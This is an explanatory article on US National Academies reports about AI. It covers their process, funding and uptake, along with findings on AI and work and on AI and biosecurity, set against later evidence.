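# Reports on artificial intelligence by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine

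## How are National Academies reports on AI made, and what authority do they have?

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private, nonprofit institution that advises the United States government on science and technology under a congressional charter President Lincoln signed in 1863. Their *Purpose* page lists three member bodies: the National Academy of Sciences (1863), the National Academy of Engineering (1964) and the National Academy of Medicine. Existing members elect new ones as an honour for distinction in their fields, but volunteer committees do most of the advising, and many of the volunteers are not members. The institution cannot make rules, and no agency has to follow its recommendations.

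The National Academies now regularly write about AI. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) highlights a 2025 report on the future of work, a 2025 report on AI in biotechnology, and a short 2026 document on cybersecurity. The Academies have also produced a report on machine learning in safety-critical systems, meaning engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, and one advising the Department of Energy on AI for science.

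The remaining AI work varies in subject and format. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page lists two special publications on health from spring 2025, one about generative AI in medicine and one containing a code of conduct. It also lists workshops on medical diagnosis and cancer care, and a September 2025 feature on how state and local governments use AI. The National Academies' *Transforming Transportation* (2026) covers AI together with digitalization and automation. The work also covers electricity, because AI needs a great deal of power and may help run the grid. The National Academies scheduled a two-day workshop on the grid for October 2026, including a discussion of whether AI agents could realistically operate it on their own.

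### From request to release

Consensus studies have the most authority. In these, an appointed committee agrees on findings and usually on recommendations. The Energy Department study, *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), is a convenient example because its dates are public. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on vast and varied data and then adapt to many tasks.

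Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a project should have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. The Energy Department requested this study in 2024, but Congress or a private funder can also initiate one.

Staff and board members then work with the sponsor to write the statement of task, which lists the questions the study must answer, and to set the study's duration and cost. Under the procedure the National Academies described in 2016, the executive committee of the governing board had to approve the task, work plan and budget. Three Energy Department offices helped write the questions for the foundation-model study. The questions covered promising uses, ways to combine the models with older kinds of scientific computing, ways to make the results trustworthy, and priority areas for investment, along with the trade-offs against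 other methods. A sponsor probably has more influence at this stage than at any later one. For example, a committee asked to name the best areas for investment can still answer "none", but it isn't encouraged to.

The Academies then choose the committee. Candidates declare their interests, and the National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflict of Interest, and Independence* policies cover the mix of views, financial conflicts and members' independence from the sponsor. Committee selection has also been subject to law since 1997, when federally funded committees came under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer advocacy group. Congress told the Academies to exclude people with direct conflicts unless their expertise was essential and nobody else had it. Dona Crawford, a retired associate director of Lawrence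 Livermore National Laboratory, chaired the foundation-model committee, which had eleven members, mostly university researchers. Only two members belonged to one of the three academies.

The committee met once in person, in March 2025, and fifteen times online. It held its listed information-gathering sessions between February and May. The National Academies thank eighteen outside speakers by name, including twelve from the Energy Department's own laboratories and three from Google DeepMind.

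Independent experts, whose names the committee does not know at this stage, then review the draft. They judge whether it answers the statement of task without going beyond it, and whether the evidence supports each finding. The report may not go to the sponsor or the public until a volunteer monitor decides that the committee has dealt adequately with the reviewers' comments and the Office of Peer Review signs off. A list of distinguished reviewers at the front of a report is therefore evidence that the draft was scrutinized, but the reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final draft before release.

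The foundation-model report came out on December 16, 2025, nearly seven months after the last listed briefing. The Academies will revise a report if the technology changes while they are preparing it. After publication, they correct small factual errors but don't otherwise update the text, even if the science has changed. This is a sensible archival rule for a slow field, but an AI report can remain the Academies' official position after it is out of date, until someone commissions another.

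### Three forms of report

Only one of the three main forms of Academies publication can correctly be cited as a finding of the Academies, though people often cite anything with the Academies' name on the cover that way.

| Form | Whose view it is | Recommendations | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus study report | The committee's, and the National Academies' official position | Usually | Over a year: the foundation-model study ran from a 2024 request to December 2025 |
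| Workshop proceedings | Each speaker's own | None from the group; speakers may offer their own | Months: a June 2022 workshop on military AI led to proceedings in 2023 |
| Rapid expert consultation | The named authors' | No policy recommendations | Short by design |

The workshop in the table shows how the confusion arises. At the meeting, which contributed to a larger study for the Air Force, Jane Pinelis, a Defense Department official, presented a four-step method for testing AI systems. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes her method in detail and reads like guidance, but neither the other participants nor the Academies endorsed the method.

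A rapid expert consultation is closer to a signed expert opinion. Three people wrote the one on cybersecurity, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), and they are responsible for its content. The institution reviews such documents before release but does not adopt their conclusions. The advantage is speed, which matters a good deal when the alternative is a text whose evidence is already half a year old.

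### Who pays, and does it matter?

Congress required the study of AI and work, and the National Science Foundation funded it. The Defense Department paid for the biosecurity study, and the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for the cybersecurity consultation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in AI risk, paid for the study on safety-critical machine learning.

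The obvious worry is that sponsors, or committee members from industry, get the results they want. The best-documented complaints come from medicine. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, examined a 14-member committee on alleged overcharging by drug makers. Two members had disclosed conflicts and seven others, enough to make a majority, had ties that the Academies had not disclosed. The Academies had also taken millions of dollars from drug companies. POGO also pointed to a 2011 report in favour of wider access to pain relief, where nine of the 19 panel members reportedly had financial ties within three years of their work on it. CSPI had earlier reported serious breaches of both the conflict rule and the balance rule, counting any relevant financial tie from the previous five years.

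None of those cases involves AI, but AI committees also draw on industry. The National Academies list twelve people on the committee for *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*. One led Microsoft's biosecurity platform, and another headed Google DeepMind's tests of language models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Two were executives at the biotechnology companies Ginkgo Bioworks and Avidity Biosciences. Of the academics, one consulted for Microsoft and one had spent about ten days as an expert participant in research for OpenAI. The Academies published all of this in the members' biographies, unlike in the case of the committee that POGO criticised. It would also be hard to assemble a competent committee on this subject without anyone from the companies that build the models.

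The Academies address the worry mainly through rules that require disclosure, a check on whether a sponsor is suitable, and anonymous review, and that deny the sponsor an early copy. These rules should be fairly good at catching conclusions that the evidence does not support. They do much less to prevent bias in the choice of speakers or of questions, which the sponsor helps to write. In the foundation-model study, two thirds of the speakers worked at laboratories that stood to gain if the department invested more in such models. Those speakers also knew the most about the subject, so the proportion does not by itself prove bias. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by comparing drafts, because the drafts and the reviewers' comments stay confidential after the report is released.

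### Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026

Dependence on sponsors also means that the work shrinks when they leave. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reported that the National Research Council, which runs the studies, had deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, before the second Trump administration. The administration's contract cancellations then made the council's finances much worse. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, put the losses at more than 50 federal contracts. The council cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and folded five program divisions into two centers with fewer boards and committees.

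The council's spending fell 8%, from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. Spending on direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell 14%, while the money it passes on as grants and fellowships rose. Spending from National Science Foundation funds fell 27% and from NASA funds 20%, but spending from Energy Department funds rose 10%. A spokesperson cautioned that one year's spending partly reflects awards from earlier years, so these percentages do not measure cancellations. The parent Academy still finished 2025 with a $3.6 million surplus, helped by higher membership dues, more donations and a hiring freeze.

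These accounts do not separate AI from other subjects or name an AI study that the cuts stopped. Private funding may only partly protect the Academies' work from the cuts. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current consensus study, told Zhang that staff shortages had also affected activities funded largely by philanthropy.

The larger threat is political and comes from a dispute over climate science. In May 2026, eleven Republican lawmakers suggested cutting off the Academies' funding, and the White House showed interest (Zhang, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies*). In July, President Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies from federal funding. Some of the critics' arguments resemble POGO's. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) describes a letter from House Republicans that alleged conflicts of interest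 on a climate committee and objected to its foundation sponsors as progressive. By August, the Academies had hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator.

### Grades of uptake

A report's influence on government is separate from its quality, and "influence" can mean several things. The weakest form is citation, where an official or legislator names the report. A stronger form is similar policy, where a government does something that resembles a recommendation. The strongest is adoption, where a government acts because the report recommended it. A claim of adoption requires at least evidence that the recommendation came before the action, and some sign that it led to the action, such as an official giving the report as the reason.

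The best historical candidate for adoption is the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966). In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting for his own agency, the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the Academy for a committee on automatic language processing. All three agencies had been funding research on machine translation for about a decade, and all three paid for the committee, which became known as ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. *Language and Machines*, the committee's report, severely criticized the research the agencies had been funding.

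The committee considered only the needs of American scientists and officials, chiefly translation from Russian. It found no shortage of translators. About 500 were registered with the Washington employment service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. According to the report's figures, cited by Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, a close reading of the report thirty years later, the Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, with people correcting the output, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee concluded that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in prospect. It recommended nine lines of practical work, including better evaluation and machine aids for human translators, but no research on fully automatic translation.

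Funding then collapsed. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American support for the field for about twenty years. Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, directly blames the committee's recommendations and adds that the National Science Foundation gave machine translation no further attention until 1985. The funders had asked for the advice and did roughly what it implied.

Some of the fall had other causes. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan closed in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and the Georgetown project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Others continued after the report, including Lehmann's own group at the University of Texas, which lasted until 1975. That fits poorly with his description of an abrupt cut-off. The committee seems to have hastened a decline that was already under way.

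The report also did unintended damage. Before publication, Academy officials feared that readers would take it as a reason to stop funding all computational linguistics, so they asked the committee's chairman, John R. Pierce, for a separate statement. He proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research at four or five centers, but the general impression was still that the whole enterprise had failed. The committee had also presented some of its evidence unevenly. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the main text quoted one of the dissatisfied translators at length.

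*Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* looks at first like a quicker success, because the Energy Department is now spending heavily on the kind of work it recommended. The committee urged the department to invest in foundation models, especially where it had an advantage in data or expertise, and to combine them with conventional simulation, which remains easier to interpret and stays closer to physical law. The committee also considered whether the department should compete with the large technology companies at all, and concluded that private firms would not meet the government's needs.

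But the policy came before the committee's report, which was released on December 16, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order President Trump signed on November 24 and published in the Federal Register, directed the Department of Energy to build a national platform for AI in science, including foundation models for particular scientific fields. On December 10, the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million in awards. The American Institute of Physics reported that $30 million of this would go to Argonne National Laboratory for a consortium to build scientific AI models.

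The department may have had a reviewed copy before the public did, since the preface is dated October. But Trump's order doesn't mention the study, and the resemblance has a simpler explanation. The department was already moving in this direction, and it sponsored the study, helped write its questions and supplied most of its speakers. The press release *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused with Traditional Computational Methods* (Lowry, 2025) advises the department to "continue to invest".

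Later actions that match the study's recommendations don't necessarily result from them either. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in the Genesis Mission. The committee had recommended partnerships with industry and universities, but the president had also done so in the November order, so the grade here is similar policy rather than adoption. If the department adopts any of the study's advice, it is more likely to be the narrower technical recommendations, such as that the department lead the development of methods for checking a foundation model's results and stating how uncertain they are.

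## What did the study of AI and work find, and what came of it?

Section 5105 of the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act required a study of how AI would affect American workers. The resulting consensus study, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, is dated 2025 but came out in November 2024. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, co-chaired the ten-member committee. The other members included the labour economists David Autor and Lawrence Katz and employees of Microsoft, J.P. Morgan Chase and the payroll company ADP. The Academies had covered the subject in 2017, in *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce*, and the new committee had to update that work after the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

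### The eleven findings

The committee found that AI had improved very quickly and that further large advances were highly likely, though experts disagreed about the details and timing. Current systems still made things up, showed bias and reasoned badly. The committee also found that AI could raise productivity a great deal, but firms would probably have to invest in new skills and new ways of organising work to get the full benefit, and the gains might not reach most people's wages. It found that the effect on jobs depends on institutions and politics as well as on the technology, and that employers can use AI to help workers as well as to replace them. Other findings cover education, the need for better measurement, and risks such as bias and threats to security, which will affect how fast employers adopt AI.

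The productivity findings depend on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things that build on it. To get its full value, organizations have to change how they work as well as buy it. A hospital that installs a good diagnostic model, for example, will work much as before until it decides who may act on the output, trains them, and changes its rules about who signs off. When the committee wrote, AI had had a minimal effect on the productivity of the whole economy, perhaps because few firms had adopted it.

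The National Academies committee cited estimates that AI could roughly double the growth rate of US gross domestic product (GDP), from about 1.4% a year to 3%. At the higher rate, an economy of size 100 would grow to about 134 in ten years instead of 115, making it about 17% larger. The committee stressed that the size and timing of any gain were highly uncertain, and that more fraud and misinformation could lower productivity in some cases.

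### The argument from expertise

The committee thought the number of jobs AI might eliminate was the wrong thing to focus on, and it was scathing about past forecasts of that kind. In 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, and gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97% chance of computerisation. Employment in those four occupations then grew 19% in seven years.

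The committee was more concerned with the value of expertise, by which it meant the knowledge or skill needed for a particular task, such as baking bread or coding an app. Employers pay well for expertise only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent fatal collisions. In 2021 the median controller earned $131,000 and the median guard $31,500, because most controllers could fill in for a guard at short notice, but a guard couldn't fill in for a controller.

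New tools can raise or lower the value of expertise. Radar makes an air traffic controller's knowledge more valuable, since without it the controller could do little but watch the sky. Satellite navigation made the knowledge of London taxi drivers, who had painstakingly memorised the city's streets, less valuable. There are as many of these drivers as ever, but their earnings fell about 10% when Uber entered the market.

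Something similar has happened twice on a much larger scale. Factories destroyed much of the demand for artisans, but eventually created far more demand for people who could follow rules and operate machines. A high school education was enough for most of that work. Computers then took over many of those rule-following tasks and made the judgement of doctors, lawyers and managers more valuable. But a programmer had to write down every step for a computer, and nobody can write down exactly how to recognise a chair or make a persuasive argument. AI systems learn such tasks from examples, so they can do some of the professional work that earlier computers could not.

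New kinds of work have replaced much of the work that machines took over. Autor and colleagues estimate that more than 60% of current employment is in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the people who lost the old jobs were often not the ones who got the new ones. The National Academies committee also acknowledged that the creation of new work slowed after about 1970, especially for people without four-year degrees, and no longer kept pace with automation.

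### Three scenarios

The committee described three possible futures for the next 5 to 15 years. In one, the labour market becomes more polarised. AI drafts diagnoses and legal briefs, and only the most capable experts are worth paying to finish them. Middle-skill workers lose their jobs and crowd into low-paid services. The committee had doubts about this scenario, mainly because AI might soon produce ordinary briefs and earnings reports that need no expert to finish them.

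In another scenario, AI and robots outcompete people at almost everything, and the value of human labour falls close to zero. The economist Wassily Leontief had compared this to tractors replacing horses. The committee considered the scenario economically coherent. It noted that about 60% of US national income goes to workers, so a society where labour had little value would need another way to distribute income. But it did not expect AI to displace most human work in the near future, for three reasons. Robots were still poor at dexterous work in unpredictable places, such as plumbing or helping an elderly person to bathe. Workers would be scarce, since the Congressional Budget Office expected the US population to grow only 0.3% a year between 2023 and 2053. And people had always found new kinds of work before.

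The reason about robots seems the strongest of these. Slow population growth protects workers only if employers still want them, and in this scenario they might not. The historical argument has a similar weakness, because earlier machines mostly could not do the new work they created, but AI might be able to. So a lot depends on robotics, where the committee conceded that models trained on video and sound as well as text could bring sudden advances.

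In the remaining, hopeful scenario, AI restores the value of widely held skills by letting people with moderate training do more expert work. The committee called this speculative and gave the example of nurse practitioners, registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose illness and prescribe drugs, work that only doctors once did. Their numbers rose from 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, and their median salary in 2021 was $123,000. AI could supply medical facts and guide them through unfamiliar procedures, but they would supply the judgement. An untrained person with the same software would still be dangerous. People acquire that judgement almost entirely by working under experienced colleagues, so this scenario depends on junior jobs where they can learn it.

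### Later evidence on AI and jobs

The committee's description of AI went out of date fastest. In its chapter on work, the committee treated GPT-4, from March 2023, as the state of the art, though it warned in a footnote that readers would meet stronger models. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise in scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, and a 2025 test in which AI matched or beat industry professionals on nearly half of a set of economically valuable tasks. Models have become much stronger since then. They still make mistakes, but it is now much harder to argue that poor reasoning will keep AI from having much effect on office work. The committee got the direction right, since it expected AI to match people soon at many professional tasks.

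It also wrote when unemployment was very low, 3.5% in the spring of 2023, and saw no sign of a jobless future. That still looks right for the workforce as a whole. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use ADP's payroll service. They sorted occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Employment rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most susceptible fifth between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

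Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, and to a lesser extent from more of them leaving. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them.

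The study does not establish that AI caused this. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT's release, and it shrinks when the researchers control for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the US and the UK.

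Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in unemployment figures. They used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without a degree, and found no significant increase. Including people who wanted a job but fell outside the usual definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

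Both results could be correct. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also argue that the household survey is too imprecise to track such narrow groups. On balance, young people are probably finding it harder to get into exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

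The committee thought that any fall in demand for workers would probably show up more as lower pay than as fewer jobs, but employers in the ADP data have adjusted the number of people they employ, not base pay. The decline in junior jobs is also a problem for the hopeful scenario, which relies on judgement that people would acquire in those jobs.

### Later evidence on productivity

The committee's growth figures probably refer to productivity, or output per hour worked, rather than GDP, which can also grow because people work more hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that nonfarm business output grew 2.5% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, with productivity growing 2.1% and hours 0.4%. The committee's starting figure of 1.4% is low for GDP growth but close to the 1.5% a year at which productivity grew in the previous business cycle.

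If so, productivity growth is now almost halfway between its two figures. At 2.1% a year, productivity would rise about 23% in ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the same rate for the year to the third quarter of 2026.

AI has probably contributed little to productivity growth so far. The current business cycle began three years before ChatGPT. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which fits the committee's view that general-purpose technologies take time to raise productivity. AI may already be having an effect in the information sector. According to the Federal Reserve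 Bank of St. Louis' *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

### A slow study of a fast technology

The committee held its only in-person meeting in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and the report appeared twenty months later. Some of the text is dated, such as a passage that describes prompt engineering, the craft of writing queries for chatbots, as a job that had barely existed a year earlier and was now in high demand.

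On this timetable, a study's description of AI is out of date by the time people read it. The committee argued that nobody should rely on a single forecast anyway. It advised governments to choose policies that would work across many possible technologies and timelines, to track changes closely, and to plan for a wide range of scenarios, including radical improvements in AI. This advice has held up much better than its account of what AI could do.

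But the report is also hard to act on. Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*, a news article from the time of the release, described its tone as measured and often passive, and suggested that the committee could have been more active in its recommendations. That criticism seems fair, since 17 of the 28 "opportunities" listed in the report's summary begin with the word "Support", usually followed by some kind of research. The summary also doesn't name any change in the labour market that should trigger a particular policy. A government could agree with nearly all of the report and still not know what to do about a 19% gap in employment among young workers.

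### Uptake

The committee gave more specific advice about measurement, which the Academies' news release, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024), put first. The committee recommended that governments and others track the use of AI and its effects on workers in near real time, set up partnerships to share private data on skills and wages, and explore creating a nonprofit with a government charter to support the sharing. It named LinkedIn, Indeed and ADP as companies with useful data, and warned that competition and privacy made companies reluctant to share it.

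Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reported that Brynjolfsson was working with ADP's Nela Richardson, who had also sat on the committee, on a live dashboard that tracks AI's effect on entry-level work. The project puts one of the committee's ideas into practice, but it is a private project, not a government one. It also means that the most detailed evidence on the report's claims about jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, the committee's co-chair.

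Government action has so far resembled the report's advice, but there is no clear sign that the report caused it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers, partly through scenario planning. That is close to what the committee wanted, but many people were calling for better data on AI and jobs by then.

Others have reached the same conclusion as the committee. According to Legis1 (2026), a June 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that federal labour statistics may be poorly equipped to track disruption from AI. In August, Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) also argued that good policy would need more and better data. These complaints don't show that the committee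 influenced anyone. If anything, they suggest that the government had still not done much of what the committee advised.

The Academies returned to the subject with a one-day workshop on March 30, 2026, which more than 500 people attended online. The announcement, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Education and Workforce Trajectories in Tech* (National Academies, 2026), listed as one topic how AI is changing the value of human expertise, the central idea of the 2024 study. *Navigating the Turbulent Future of AI and Work* (Frueh, 2026) describes a discussion mainly about education and training. Kristin Lauter, of Meta's AI research laboratory, said that people will still need deep knowledge of a subject to judge what a model produces. Bryan Twarek, of the Computer Science Teachers Association, cited a survey in which 81% of school teachers considered AI foundational but only 42% felt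 prepared to teach it. Antonio Delgado said that Miami Dade College had set up associate and bachelor's degrees in applied AI, and that a consortium it co-founded now helps other community colleges build their own AI programmes. These were the speakers' own views. Better courses will do less good if employers keep cutting back on hiring beginners.

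## What did the study of AI and biosecurity find, and has it held up?

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a study of how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, meaning the risks that people will misuse dangerous microbes and toxins. The Defense Department commissioned the study from the Academies, whose committee published its consensus report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025), in March 2025. According to Fuller's (2025) news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the co-chairs were Lynda Stuart, who used to run the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan.

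The committee focused on threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic. It studied AI-enabled biological tools, which are models trained on biological data. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024. Because it used no classified information, it assessed what the tools could do but did not estimate how likely an attack was.

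### Capability uplift

The committee tried to measure capability uplift (∆AI), or what AI lets someone do beyond what they could do without it. Many dangerous pathogens already exist in nature, and scientists can already predict some traits of viruses with older methods. An AI tool that only matches those methods adds nothing to ∆AI.

Bioengineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. In drug discovery, for example, AI can propose thousands of candidate molecules in days, a task that would probably take researchers years. Someone then has to make and test the promising ones, and the results help improve the next designs. The National Academies committee found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and to some extent with learning from results. It helps much less with making and testing a physical product, so production remained a serious barrier.

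Automated laboratories could lower that barrier. When the committee wrote, most were suited to only one kind of work and needed a lot of money and human labour. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories that can run experiments with little or no human participation. But it notes that people still have to make and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it has practical use.

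### Toxins, altered pathogens and new viruses

The committee assessed three harmful applications separately. It found that existing tools could design and redesign toxins. A toxin is a molecule that can't reproduce, and the committee expected the harm to be local and well short of an epidemic.

The National Academies committee was less sure about changes to existing pathogens. AI tools might be able to model very specific features linked to virulence, which is how severe a disease a pathogen causes, but the committee found the available data limited, noisy and often inconsistent. Virulence also depends on interactions between many parts of the pathogen, its host and the environment, which the models could not capture well.

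The committee concluded that no available tool could design a new virus, and it knew of no dataset that could train such a tool. This finding matters most to the report's reassuring tone, because the committee thought the ability to design a new virus would raise the risk of a pandemic more than any other development.

The committee also argued from chaos theory that even the best AI might never predict how a new virus would evolve, because small changes in a complex system can have large and unpredictable effects. This argument is much weaker than the one from missing data. It may be true over the long run, but it has little bearing on whether a model can design a virus that works at all.

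### Why watch the data?

AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures, most of which individual laboratories had contributed to a public database over decades. The committee considered this typical. A model can't learn a relationship that nobody has measured, and biological measurements are slow and laborious. So a large, reliable new dataset should give early warning of a new capability. The committee called this a "leading indicator".

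Genome sequences alone did not seem to be enough. By October 2024 a public repository held more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured how the virus behaved for only a small fraction of them. The National Academies committee also considered the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The data on these viruses are unusually good, but designers still needed repeated rounds of laboratory work to get what they wanted.

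This reasoning led to the committee's most original recommendation, an "if-then" strategy. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, would name in advance the data and capabilities that should lead to closer scrutiny. In one of the committee's examples, if developers produce a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, the government should assess the risk that someone could use it to develop a weapon. In practice, officials would first choose a benchmark for "predictably", then track models against it and start the assessment when one passed. Developers could keep working on the model unless the assessment led to a further rule.

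The assessment would draw on a framework from the Academies' 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. The framework has four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what resources and expertise an attacker would need, and how well others could prevent or limit the harm. A model could be easy to use and still add little danger if making the weapon required a large, skilled team. The committee's conclusions are mostly about the technology, so they aren't a full judgement of risk under this framework.

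The strategy is sensible for a fast-changing field because it does not depend on forecasts. Its weakness is that the committee gave examples but no thresholds, so an official could not tell from the report how reliable a model has to be before the government must act.

### Open data and dangerous data

The report's other six recommendations are mostly about using AI more. The committee wanted agencies to keep funding research on infectious agents, to build surveillance networks that detect outbreaks, and to pay for AI tools that help design vaccines and treatments. It also proposed a partnership with industry that the government could activate in an emergency. The partnership would resemble Operation Warp Speed, the programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines.

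A good argument for this emphasis is that someone defending against a disease may need to make only a single protein, such as an antibody, which is far easier than making a virus. In early 2020, scientists waited six weeks after the release of the new coronavirus's genome for the structure of its spike protein, the usual target for vaccines. The National Academies committee estimated that AI could now predict a similar structure in hours. So the same tools might help defenders more than attackers, at least for now.

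In its remaining recommendations, the committee asked federal agencies to create public, well-curated datasets for training AI, to treat biological databases as strategic assets, and to explore central repositories. These requests are in some tension with the warning that data makes dangerous capabilities possible.

Most biological data present no conflict, since better datasets on crop genes or human cells wouldn't help anyone start a pandemic. But the committee's list of data to watch includes clear links between viral sequences and virulence, and government research on infectious agents is an obvious source of such data. An agency that assesses a dataset only after publishing it can't take the data back. In the statement of task, the National Academies had asked for ways to reduce the risks from government datasets, but none of the seven recommendations covers when an agency should withhold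 one.

The committee had reasons to be wary of restrictions. It heard that AlphaFold 3's access rules had delayed expert researchers who wanted to use it to design an mpox vaccine by several weeks. Still, a check before publication, limited to the few kinds of data on the committee's list, would have fitted the if-then strategy without burdening most biologists.

### AI-designed bacteriophages

Research that began to appear later in 2025 tested the study's conclusion about new viruses. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The models generated hundreds of genomes based on a well-studied bacteriophage, and 16 of them produced working viruses in laboratory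 tests. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, the work could help doctors treat bacterial infections that resist natural bacteriophages.

The study does not strictly contradict the committee, because the committee's claim was about design from scratch and these researchers started from an existing virus. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, called the results "novel variants" of it. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* stresses that the study doesn't show AI can design a pandemic virus.

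But the bacteriophage study narrows the verdict a good deal. In March 2025 a reader could reasonably have concluded that designing any whole virus was well beyond AI. That is no longer true, though nobody has shown AI designing a virus that could cause an epidemic in people. The committee almost certainly knew the field was moving this way, since Brian Hie, who is listed last on the bacteriophage study, also wrote the report's technical appendix (Hie, 2025, in *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design*).

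The work also weakens the case for treating new data as an early sign of new capabilities. The committee considered DNA sequences one of the few plentiful kinds of biological data. If better models can get new capabilities from existing data, officials who watch only for new datasets will get their warning late. For more dangerous viruses, Scientific American reports that experts don't know whether a model would need data on a particular virus or could extrapolate from a general collection of viral genomes, which would be harder to guard against. One expert said people in the field have little sense of how fast the capability is growing.

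The study supports the committee on physical production, since the researchers had to make and test their designs and only a minority worked. The if-then example about viruses that can replicate now looks well chosen too, though it also shows that thresholds are missing. Officials could argue that 16 successes among hundreds of designs is not "predictable", or that a virus harmless to people doesn't count. They could just as easily argue that it is time to start an assessment. Two researchers writing in *Science*, quoted by Common Dreams, took something like the latter view and warned that governance had not kept up with the technology.

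### Gaps in DNA screening

Since production is the main barrier, access to synthetic DNA matters a lot. Many companies that make it to order check both the sequence and the customer. The committee called this an important but imperfect checkpoint, and warned that current screening might not detect every worrying AI-generated design. It wanted more research on better screening methods, including ones that use AI.

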